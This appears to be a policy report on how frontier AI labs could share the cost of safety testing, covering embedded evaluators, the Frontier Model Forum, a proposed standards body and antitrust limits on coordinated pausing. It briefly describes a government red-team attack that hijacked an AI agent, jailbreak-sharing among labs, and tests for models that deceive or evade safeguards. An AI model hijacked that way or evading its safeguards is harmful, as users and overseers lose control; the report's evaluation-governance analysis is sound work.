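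Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retreat from. Mother Jones argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can examine. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms that the assessors themselves published support much of the criticism.

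OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. However, the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI had a detailed proposal to follow. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. One of its staff described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks it is good that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but agrees that this doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

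By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what their agreement covered. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke of Apollo said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions on access could prevent Apollo from answering its main questions. Apollo's eventual report should clarify the dispute, because Apollo can list the questions it was unable to assess.

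Embedded evaluators are harder to share than test suites. An evaluator can reuse its methods and software at another lab, but not the confidential information that makes its work at each lab useful. Every lab therefore needs its own team for weeks or months, and most of the expense is a running cost.

### Whether a common fund would help

An evaluator that relies on one lab for its income could lose all of it by reporting bad results. If five labs contributed equally to a common fund and one left over a bad result, the fund would lose only a fifth of its income. The fund could give evaluators more security by collecting three years of contributions in advance and paying a fixed fee whatever they found. This would largely meet the Forum's condition that evaluators should not lose their funding over unflattering results.

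A fund could also help evaluators hire more people. Transluce is doing its OpenAI pilot without a fee, so it has to pay its staff with money from elsewhere. But some evaluators might refuse the fund's money because part of their credibility comes from not taking payment from labs.

Money would not solve the problem of access. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, yet it still decides which staff Transluce can send and what they can see. A common fund would help more if labs agreed in advance to admit any qualified evaluator the fund chose, on standard terms. That would stop a lab from picking the most lenient evaluator or withholding access from one that had criticised it.

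Labs would also have to give up control of the fund. They compete, but all of them might prefer evaluators that rarely find reasons to delay a release, so a board of lab executives could choose lenient evaluators even if no single lab had influence over them. Independent board members and some public money would reduce that risk. The board would still need strict rules on evaluators' other business with labs, since paying Accenture from a common fund would not end its separate work with Anthropic.

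### Whether labs act on what outsiders find

An independent evaluation does little good if the lab ignores its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies respond to such findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and counts 1,120 distinct findings in them.

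The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under the labs' own frameworks, and 179 of the 211 met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

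Labs may have acted on some of the 86% of findings that the study counted as having no response, since a company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. But labs have a reason to publicise their improvements, so the small number of documented fixes is still worrying. The researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent action.

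Governments did little to fill the gap. The researchers found some policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, based on those in industries such as food, energy and finance. A lab would then have to explain what it had done about a finding, and someone else would check.

Labs sometimes act quickly on outside findings. In 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. They combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI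 and UK AISI* (2025) says this kind of work has improved security.

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix those flaws, because they exposed its customers to attack and fixing them would not make the product less useful. A lab gains less from acting on a finding that its model can help someone make a pathogen, and it may have to block some legitimate biology questions or delay a release. Sharing an evaluator makes such a finding cheaper to obtain but does not reduce what the lab gives up by acting on it.

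## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

A common fund for evaluators or a shared set of tests would need an organisation to run it. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which has six large AI companies as members but isn't known to test models itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It might run tests, but as of early December 2026 the companies do not appear to have launched it.

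### How the FMF works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, but it does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. It concentrates on serious threats to public safety, especially cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its job is to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies exchange information with one another, governments and academics.

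Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The FMF's account of its governance and funding gives no budget or staff count. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the FMF also promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives. It still listed the advisory board as part of its governance in 2024, but its current description mentions only the board of member representatives. People outside the member companies may therefore have no formal say in what the FMF does.

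To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing their risks, and support outside evaluations, according to the FMF's *Membership*. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and commit to funding the FMF for at least three years. The FMF counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for a year or more, so a company can qualify while trailing the leaders by several months.

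The three-year commitment would suit a pool, because members could not leave as soon as a test produced an embarrassing result. The condition on safety reviews is weaker than it sounds, because a company has to show only that a review could delay a release, not that one ever has.

### What members tell one another

In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts by outsiders to break into or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. A brief by the Frontier Model Forum describes how the agreement works. If one lab discovers a jailbreak, for example, it can warn the other five, which can then try it on their own models. The labs may use the information only for safety and security.

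This is a modest form of cost sharing, since five labs do not have to discover the jailbreak themselves. But each lab still has to turn the warning into a test and run it, and the FMF has not described any requirement to do so.

Labs may also use the shared information to train their models to resist attacks. That is sensible, but a model trained on this material can't be reliably tested with it. If the FMF started a pool of tests, it would have to keep the test questions separate from the warnings its members exchange.

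Rivals have good reasons to share warnings. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a lab that warns its rivals can hope for a warning in return. Sending one costs little and does not delay a release. The labs would have a similar reason to warn each other about distillation, in which a company saves some development costs by training its model on a rival's outputs. The FMF's published terms do not mention distillation, although someone who broke into a lab's systems to do it would presumably count as a threat. This cooperation is weak evidence that labs would cooperate on testing, because testing can also cost each lab weeks of sales.

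The FMF says the first year of sharing led to specific safety improvements at member companies. It gives no examples, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share information or whether they share anything that would embarrass them. The secrecy is partly justified, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The FMF could still publish the number of warnings and the percentage that led to a fix.

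The members have also agreed on some methods. A Frontier Model Forum brief on biological testing separates tests of general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge and automation. It also divides the creation of a biological threat into six stages, from the initial idea to increasing the harm after release. Labs could use these categories to see which stages they all test and which they all neglect, and jointly pay for the missing tests. The Forum planned to map particular threats onto the categories for a similar purpose.

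The FMF's report on capability assessments also helps by describing procedures that a lab can follow. In late 2026 the FMF also released a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, open for comment until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Common methods save each lab some design work and make results easier to compare, but each lab still has to find its own virologists and buy its own zero-days.

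### The AI Safety Fund

With the AI Safety Fund, the FMF's members came closer to pooling their money. The four founding companies and several donors, including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Its main purpose was to pay independent researchers to develop new evaluations and red-teaming methods for dangerous capabilities. The founders did not say how much of the money came from the labs.

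In December 2025, the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several grants for building tests. SecureBio received one for evaluations of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The University of Illinois received another to study the cyber risks of agents that use computers, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

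A pool should pay for tests like these, but the grants are small. The average grant was at least $450,000. At the prices that Canal of EquiStamp quoted, $450,000 would buy four to nine zero-days and leave nothing for staff.

The process was also slow. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grants about a year later. In between, OpenAI released o3 and gpt-oss-120b. Grants can support research that takes several years, but a lab that needs a harder test before its next release can't wait a year for work on it to start.

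The fund has also become less independent of the labs. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first, with a planned advisory committee of independent experts, people from AI companies and experienced grant-makers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the FMF has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. A body that the labs control now manages funding for SecureBio and Apollo Research, which test those labs' models. There is no public evidence that a lab has used this position to influence an evaluator, but an evaluator that hopes for another grant has a reason to soften its criticism of the labs.

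The FMF intends to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. A joint test suite could qualify, though the fund would need far more money to maintain one.

### Whether the FMF could run shared tests

The FMF could start sooner than a new organisation. It has staff, dues-paying members and some experience of funding evaluators. It has also built legal and technical arrangements for exchanging confidential information while complying with competition law. The six members would not have to negotiate all of this again before sharing a test.

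In the invented example, six labs that split the cost of building the tests, which is 8, would each pay about 1.3, plus 2 to run them, instead of 10 alone. A lab that tested while a close rival did not would still lose about 23. To reduce that loss, the FMF would have to persuade the rival to test too, and it has no known power to require this. A member it expelled would lose access to shared warnings but could keep selling its models. By contrast, INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, can make it harder for a plant to get insurance.

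Some of the labs that most need testing are also outside the FMF. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab that is not a member, though this overlooks Chinese labs such as DeepSeek. The entry conditions may make the problem worse, because a company without a credible safety process cannot join. A pool open only to members would therefore exclude the companies with the weakest testing. The FMF could fix this by letting non-members use the tests.

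Control is harder to fix. The FMF's board consists of representatives of the companies it would be testing, the same conflict of interest that a common fund run by lab executives would have. Each member would also benefit from seeing how a rival's unreleased model performed. The FMF could run a credible pool only if the board gave up control over which tests to run and what to publish.

It would need at least the following:

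- A budget that continues from year to year. If the FMF built three suites at 8 each, the cost assumed in the invented example, it would need 24 to start. Replacing a third of the tasks each year would cost another 8 annually. The six members would each pay 4 at first and about 1.3 a year after that. The AI Safety Fund, in comparison, has had a little over $10 million for all its work since 2023.
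- Custody of the hidden tests. A small staff would hold the questions and the zero-days, with no right to show them to members or to the board.
- Secure access to unreleased models. The staff would probably run the tests on each lab's own servers, so that the model never left the building. The lab would have to promise not to record the questions, and the staff would have to keep its launch plans from its rivals.
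- A rule for contributions, such as annual dues with a limit on the largest member's share. The FMF already collects fees, but an existing fee scale may not suit a much larger budget.
- A rule for publication. The FMF should publish each result within a fixed time and let labs remove only dangerous details and trade secrets. If a member refused a test or supplied the model too late, the FMF should report that as well.

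The publication rule might cause the most disagreement. The FMF has built its information sharing on confidentiality, and it warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to new reporting duties. That concern is reasonable for early warnings, but customers and regulators gain little from test results that only members can see, and a careful lab gets no public credit for testing. The FMF would have to run the tests under different rules from those for early warnings, perhaps in a separate organisation.

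### Demis Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a separate organisation with much more power. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is private and the industry pays for it, but it works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

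Under Hassabis's plan, the new body would test the most advanced models for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to evade its safeguards. It would also decide which models count as frontier. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, and the rest would come from industry, government and the open-source community. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, including ones that anyone can download, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

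Labs would initially submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a model would later have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. The body's expectations of labs it designated as frontier labs would also include publishing a report on each model, improving security, investing in safety research and helping to fix flaws after release, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*.

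Hassabis expected the body to need a lot of money to hire excellent specialists and pay for the computing power to test large models. He said the money would "likely mostly come from industry". This would pool costs, because the body would build its tests once and use them on every lab's models. Its staff would also run the tests, so it could take over some of the cost of running them. A lab would still need its own tests during training, and would still have to pay for any safeguards needed after a bad result.

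Thirty days would be a large improvement for outside testers. That is about 21 working days, just enough to meet the evaluators' own standard. But a lab could comply with "up to 30 days" by submitting its model a week before release, so the standards body would also have to set a minimum.

Moving from voluntary to compulsory tests could greatly reduce the competitive loss from waiting. In the invented example, a lab that delays release by 30 days loses 60 if its rival releases at once and only 9 if both wait. During the voluntary stage, a lab that submitted its model could still face the larger loss. Once tests were compulsory, every lab that wanted to sell a frontier model in the United States would have to submit it, and the loss would be closer to 9. Hassabis's plan could therefore reduce the loss from delay, which a shared test suite cannot do, but only after the government makes the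 tests compulsory.

Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it uncovered major risks. This might help most when several labs are close to the same dangerous capability, since none would have to pause alone. A coordinated slowdown would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back products, which raises questions under competition law.

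The proposal quickly won support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed it. OpenAI's Sam Altman signalled support, and Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that other lab leaders agreed with the general direction and that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

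Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He favoured a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block model releases from the day it opened. Hassabis's version would probably be quicker to set up and better able to pay competitive salaries, but Amodei's would avoid a voluntary stage in which the least careful labs could decline to take part.

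Hassabis expected labs to join for the prestige, because the body would test only the developers that mattered. Prestige might well attract a smaller company that wanted recognition as a frontier lab, but a company that is already famous, or that expects to fail the tests, has less reason to join. TechCentral also points out that Hassabis did not explain how a US-based body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

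### How the plan became SAFA

At first, the government seemed likely to take part. Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Officials then drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

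In the Chinese report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 writes that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

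OpenAI has acknowledged the cooperation, so it is well established. The details of SAFA are less certain because they come mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. Most other outlets have repeated that report. Stan, writing in The Next Web, notes that the outlet had not independently verified the report.

By 李's account, SAFA would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
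- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining what labs must do to fulfil the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and audit firms.

The third function could make labs' promises to evaluators more specific. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and then gave them much less. If SAFA had already defined that phrase, evaluators could have pointed to a standard that OpenAI had helped to write. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies voluntarily promised audits and third-party evaluations. SAFA could specify how long these evaluations should last and what the evaluators should be able to see.

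The working group had also discussed who might lead SAFA. Its candidates included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. The companies had not yet contacted others on the list, according to 李.

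Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises the US government's testing centre. Both know a great deal about testing but would have a conflict of interest, because METR might want SAFA to certify it as an auditor and Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI's models. SAFA would need rules on recusal.

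SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch a set of AI principles with King Charles III. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles call for developers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms but are not meant to shape future regulation. It also reports that Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August. He remains Google DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy. That may help SAFA, although he no longer directs the lab whose models it would assess.

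### Whether SAFA would run tests itself

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models directly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up with more complex ones. Some wanted tests beyond those the center runs. How the two bodies would divide the work remained unsettled.

This decision would largely determine how much SAFA saved its members. If SAFA only wrote standards and certified auditors, each lab would still have to build tests or hire someone who had already built them. A shared standard would prevent some arguments about what counts as a good test. It could also raise costs, because a lab that now runs a short set of automated tests might have to pay for a human trial.

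Certified auditors could spread some of the cost of building a test suite by using the same one at several labs, as METR does now. But SAFA, like a common fund, would have to assign the auditors itself so that labs couldn't pick the most lenient ones.

If SAFA ran the tests itself, it could build one suite for all its members and test their models in the same way. It would need virologists, security researchers, a lot of computing power and enough staff to handle several launches in the same month. Because any single suite misses some risks, it would probably be safest for SAFA to run a common core of dangerous-capability evaluations while labs and independent evaluators continue to run their own.

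Besides SAFA, OpenAI supports another new standards body, the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it expects this to produce evidence that different organisations can reuse. If a customer, an insurer and a regulator all accepted the same test result, a lab would not have to pay for three similar tests. But if several bodies set competing standards, a lab could follow the easiest and claim to meet an industry standard.

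### Whom SAFA would cover

Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to join the first round of assessments, according to 李. SAFA would decide which models were advanced enough to need assessment, so these companies could come under its standards later. The membership rules were still undecided.

SAFA would be far less useful to its members if close rivals stayed outside. In the earlier case of four rivals, each 90% likely to test, the chance that all four test is below the 75% the lab needs before it will test too. If SAFA made two of the rivals certain to test, that chance would rise to 81%, and the lab would test. But if the two rivals outside SAFA were each only 50% likely to test, the chance would be 25%, and the lab would not test even though the other two were certain to.

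Some of those rivals may not want to join. Meta's Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, ETV Bharat reports. Without a law, the other labs cannot make Meta take part.

Other companies object because they may have no say in the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who would write them and whose interests they would protect. His concern is reasonable, because three market leaders could agree on tests that they already run and can easily afford, then present any company that doesn't run them as irresponsible.

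A shared suite would partly answer Gomez's objection, because a smaller company could use tests it could not afford to build. SAFA would also need to give smaller companies and open-model developers seats on its board, as Hassabis proposed. Applying the full rules only to models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small companies the expense.

Some critics doubt that a new body is the right answer. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation, which may not solve the problem. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. SAFA's founders seem to have held a similar view in the summer, when they wanted federal oversight.

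### How the two bodies compare

The table compares the FMF with Hassabis's original proposal and with SAFA as journalists described it in September 2026.

| | FMF | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Founded in 2023 | Published in July 2026 | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Developers of frontier models from any country | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; wider membership undecided |
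| Who controls it | Members' representatives | A board with an independent majority | Leadership under discussion |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly industry | No funding rule announced |
| Government oversight | None known | Yes | None planned |
| Tests of models | None known | Yes | Undecided |
| Work on common methods | Briefs, reports and a draft rating scale | Benchmarks and tests, updated regularly | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
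| Power over releases | None known | Tests voluntary at first, compulsory later | No enforcement powers announced |

As reported, SAFA would have a private structure like FINRA's but no federal agency overseeing it. Its standards, like the FMF's, would therefore bind only the companies that chose to follow them. Its main advantage over the FMF would be a clearer mandate to set standards and check whether companies met them.

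The FMF is the better place to start a pool of tests soon, because it already has twice as many members and they have working agreements. SAFA could become the better place to hold and run the tests if its founders adopt Hassabis's proposal for an independent majority and pay for several years in advance. The labs could use both, with all six FMF members funding the tests and an independent SAFA keeping the questions and publishing the results. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would then help pay even if they did not join SAFA at the start.

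A lab could still withdraw a model from testing under either body if the results threatened its launch date. SAFA could at least announce the withdrawal, and customers and insurers might take notice. If the lab expected to lose tens of millions of dollars by waiting, it might accept the bad publicity and release the model.

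## What competition law allows labs to share

Competition law gives rivals much more freedom to share research than to agree to keep products off the market, because competitors who make such agreements usually do so to raise prices. Regulators would therefore be very suspicious if the leading labs agreed to hold back their next models until the models had passed the shared tests. Such an agreement would reduce the temptation to release early, since no lab would lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests.

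### How US law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Felstead explains the two standards courts use to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, a court finds an agreement illegal without asking whether it did any harm. Courts normally apply this rule when competitors fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, a court examines an agreement's purpose and effects, and asks whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Most US antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason.

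Whether a court applies the rule of reason or the per se rule can decide a case. Suppose five labs jointly hire virologists to write a test. Under the rule of reason, they could defend themselves by showing that the test was better and cheaper than any of them could have built alone. If they instead agreed to delay their models by a month and the court applied the per se rule, evidence that the delay had made the public safer would not help them.

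Courts applying the rule of reason may also give little weight to safety arguments. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional society defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. Labs would therefore do better to argue that joint testing improves their products or lowers their costs.

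Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it, even if its rivals then make the same decision for their own reasons. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026 would raise little concern if each company acted independently.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. A private plaintiff that wins can normally recover three times its losses, so an unlawful agreement that cost customers $20 million could cost the labs $60 million. Even if the current administration approves of a collaboration, labs have to consider who else could sue.

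### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

The table lists four kinds of cooperation in rough order of legal risk. Felstead says little about common minimum tests, so their place in the order is an inference from the general rules.

| What the labs agree to do | Legal risk | Effect on the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Build tests together | Low | Small, unless ready-made tests shorten the delay |
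| Exchange test results | Low for technical findings, higher for launch plans | Little |
| Use a common minimum test | Moderate, and higher if no member may release a model that fails | Depends on whether every close rival takes part |
| Delay releases together | High | Removes most of the loss to rivals |

Felstead thinks joint testing is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaborations under the rule of reason. The labs would still compete on their products. But a pool could also limit how much testing its members do. If five labs agreed to run only the common suite, none could win customers by testing more thoroughly.

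In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The three companies reached this agreement at regular technical meetings. A pool's rules should therefore explicitly allow any member to build and use better tests.

Whether labs can safely exchange test results depends on what rivals can learn from them. A rival learns little about a lab's plans from the score of a model already on sale, but it can learn how strong a new product will be and when to expect it if the lab shares an unreleased model's score and launch date. Felstead warns that such exchanges can weaken competition even if the labs never agree on anything. An independent evaluator could reduce the risk by keeping the scores from rivals until the model is on sale.

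Agreeing only on what a good virology test contains is much like writing any other technical standard, because each lab can still decide when to release its model. If the labs also promise not to sell a model that fails, they are restricting output. A court might weigh the benefits of that promise instead of condemning it outright, particularly if an independent body set the test, but the labs could not count on this.

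An agreement to delay releases would help careful labs most, but the source of that benefit also makes the agreement legally dangerous. In the invented two-lab example, waiting a month costs a lab 51 less if its rival waits too. Each lab saves that amount because the two have stopped competing, while customers go without both new models for the month.

Whether competition law allows an agreement depends heavily on its wording and structure. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the US law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The firm thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees purely as a restriction on output.

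Labs also need to avoid agreements about prices, even if the money would pay for safety. Two labs that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, or on a shared surcharge to cover testing, would risk outright condemnation for price fixing.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for labs to pause together when a model proves dangerous. According to Felstead's summary, each frontier model undergoes dangerous-capability evaluations. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work. They resume only after someone has analysed the dangerous capability, the necessary safeguards are in place and the models meet safety thresholds.

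Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What labs commit to | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to pause | Little risk if there is no express or implied agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to have their models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable risk of outright condemnation |
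| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor, under which a failure by one lab makes all of them pause | May work like a coordinated restriction, but the labs would have some argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | No antitrust violation |

If no law requires them to pause, the labs face a trade-off between legal safety and confidence in one another. Voluntary pausing may not make a lab confident enough in its rival to wait, because the rival can change its mind at any time. A contract could provide that confidence, but it would also give a court clear evidence of an agreement.

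Signing separate contracts with an auditor doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Each lab would promise to stop work when a competitor's model failed, presumably knowing that the competitor had promised the same. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the labs' defence.

A narrower contract would probably be legally safer. Each lab could promise the auditor only that it would hold back its own model until the model passed, so that no lab's output depended on a rival's result. But this would achieve less, because a lab whose model failed would have to wait while its rivals kept selling.

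OpenAI's Charter shows how a voluntary commitment can turn into an agreement. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it would presumably need the other project's cooperation to assist it, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could violate Section 1. The Charter is so vague about when this promise applies that the question may never arise.

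Conditional offers are harder to judge. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay saying the company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This helps rivals in an assurance game, where each lab needs to know that the others will be careful. But a plaintiff could call it an invitation to collude, particularly if a rival publicly accepted.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one.

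A lawsuit is weak evidence that an agreement existed. Felstead notes that courts have refused to find a violation when competitors merely anticipate and respond to one another's behaviour. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies did more than endorse the same idea in public. Still, the case gives labs a reason to be cautious about what they say to and about one another.

### What protection labs already have

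The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) already offers some protection for joint research. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, so the $60 million in the earlier example would fall to $20 million. They may recover their legal fees if they win.

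The act covers experiments, systematic research and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks it would probably protect labs that design red-teaming methods or benchmarks together. But it applies to people making or carrying out a contract, which may leave informal cooperation unprotected. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their own products, so a promise to delay a release could be unprotected even if the pool's work on building a test is protected.

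Standards bodies get similar treatment, which could matter for SAFA. To qualify, a body has to use open procedures, balance different interests and allow appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it, so SAFA's members would still have to be careful about what they agreed among themselves.

For more than two decades, companies could also consult guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts either zone would have helped frontier labs much, which makes sense because there are so few of them.

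The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, complains that they offered no replacement. The agencies took comments on new guidance from February to May 2026 but had not issued it by the middle of the year, when AI Central published its newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Labs can still ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The department may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Even a favourable answer doesn't bind the department in future. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided the procedure because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried than before.

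Felstead proposes several new safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company if it stays within set conditions:

- Congress could amend the NCRPA to cover development pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and follow a transparent process open to review.
- Congress could create an exemption for exchanging information about AI risks, like the one it created for cyber threats in 2015.
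- The Justice Department and the FTC could write new guidelines that either exempt joint safety research or promise to judge it under the rule of reason.

Only the amendment to the NCRPA would directly address the cost of delay. It is also the easiest to abuse, since labs could exaggerate a danger to slow a competitor that was catching up. An independent evaluator would need to confirm the danger before the labs could claim protection. New guidelines would be quicker to introduce, but they would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

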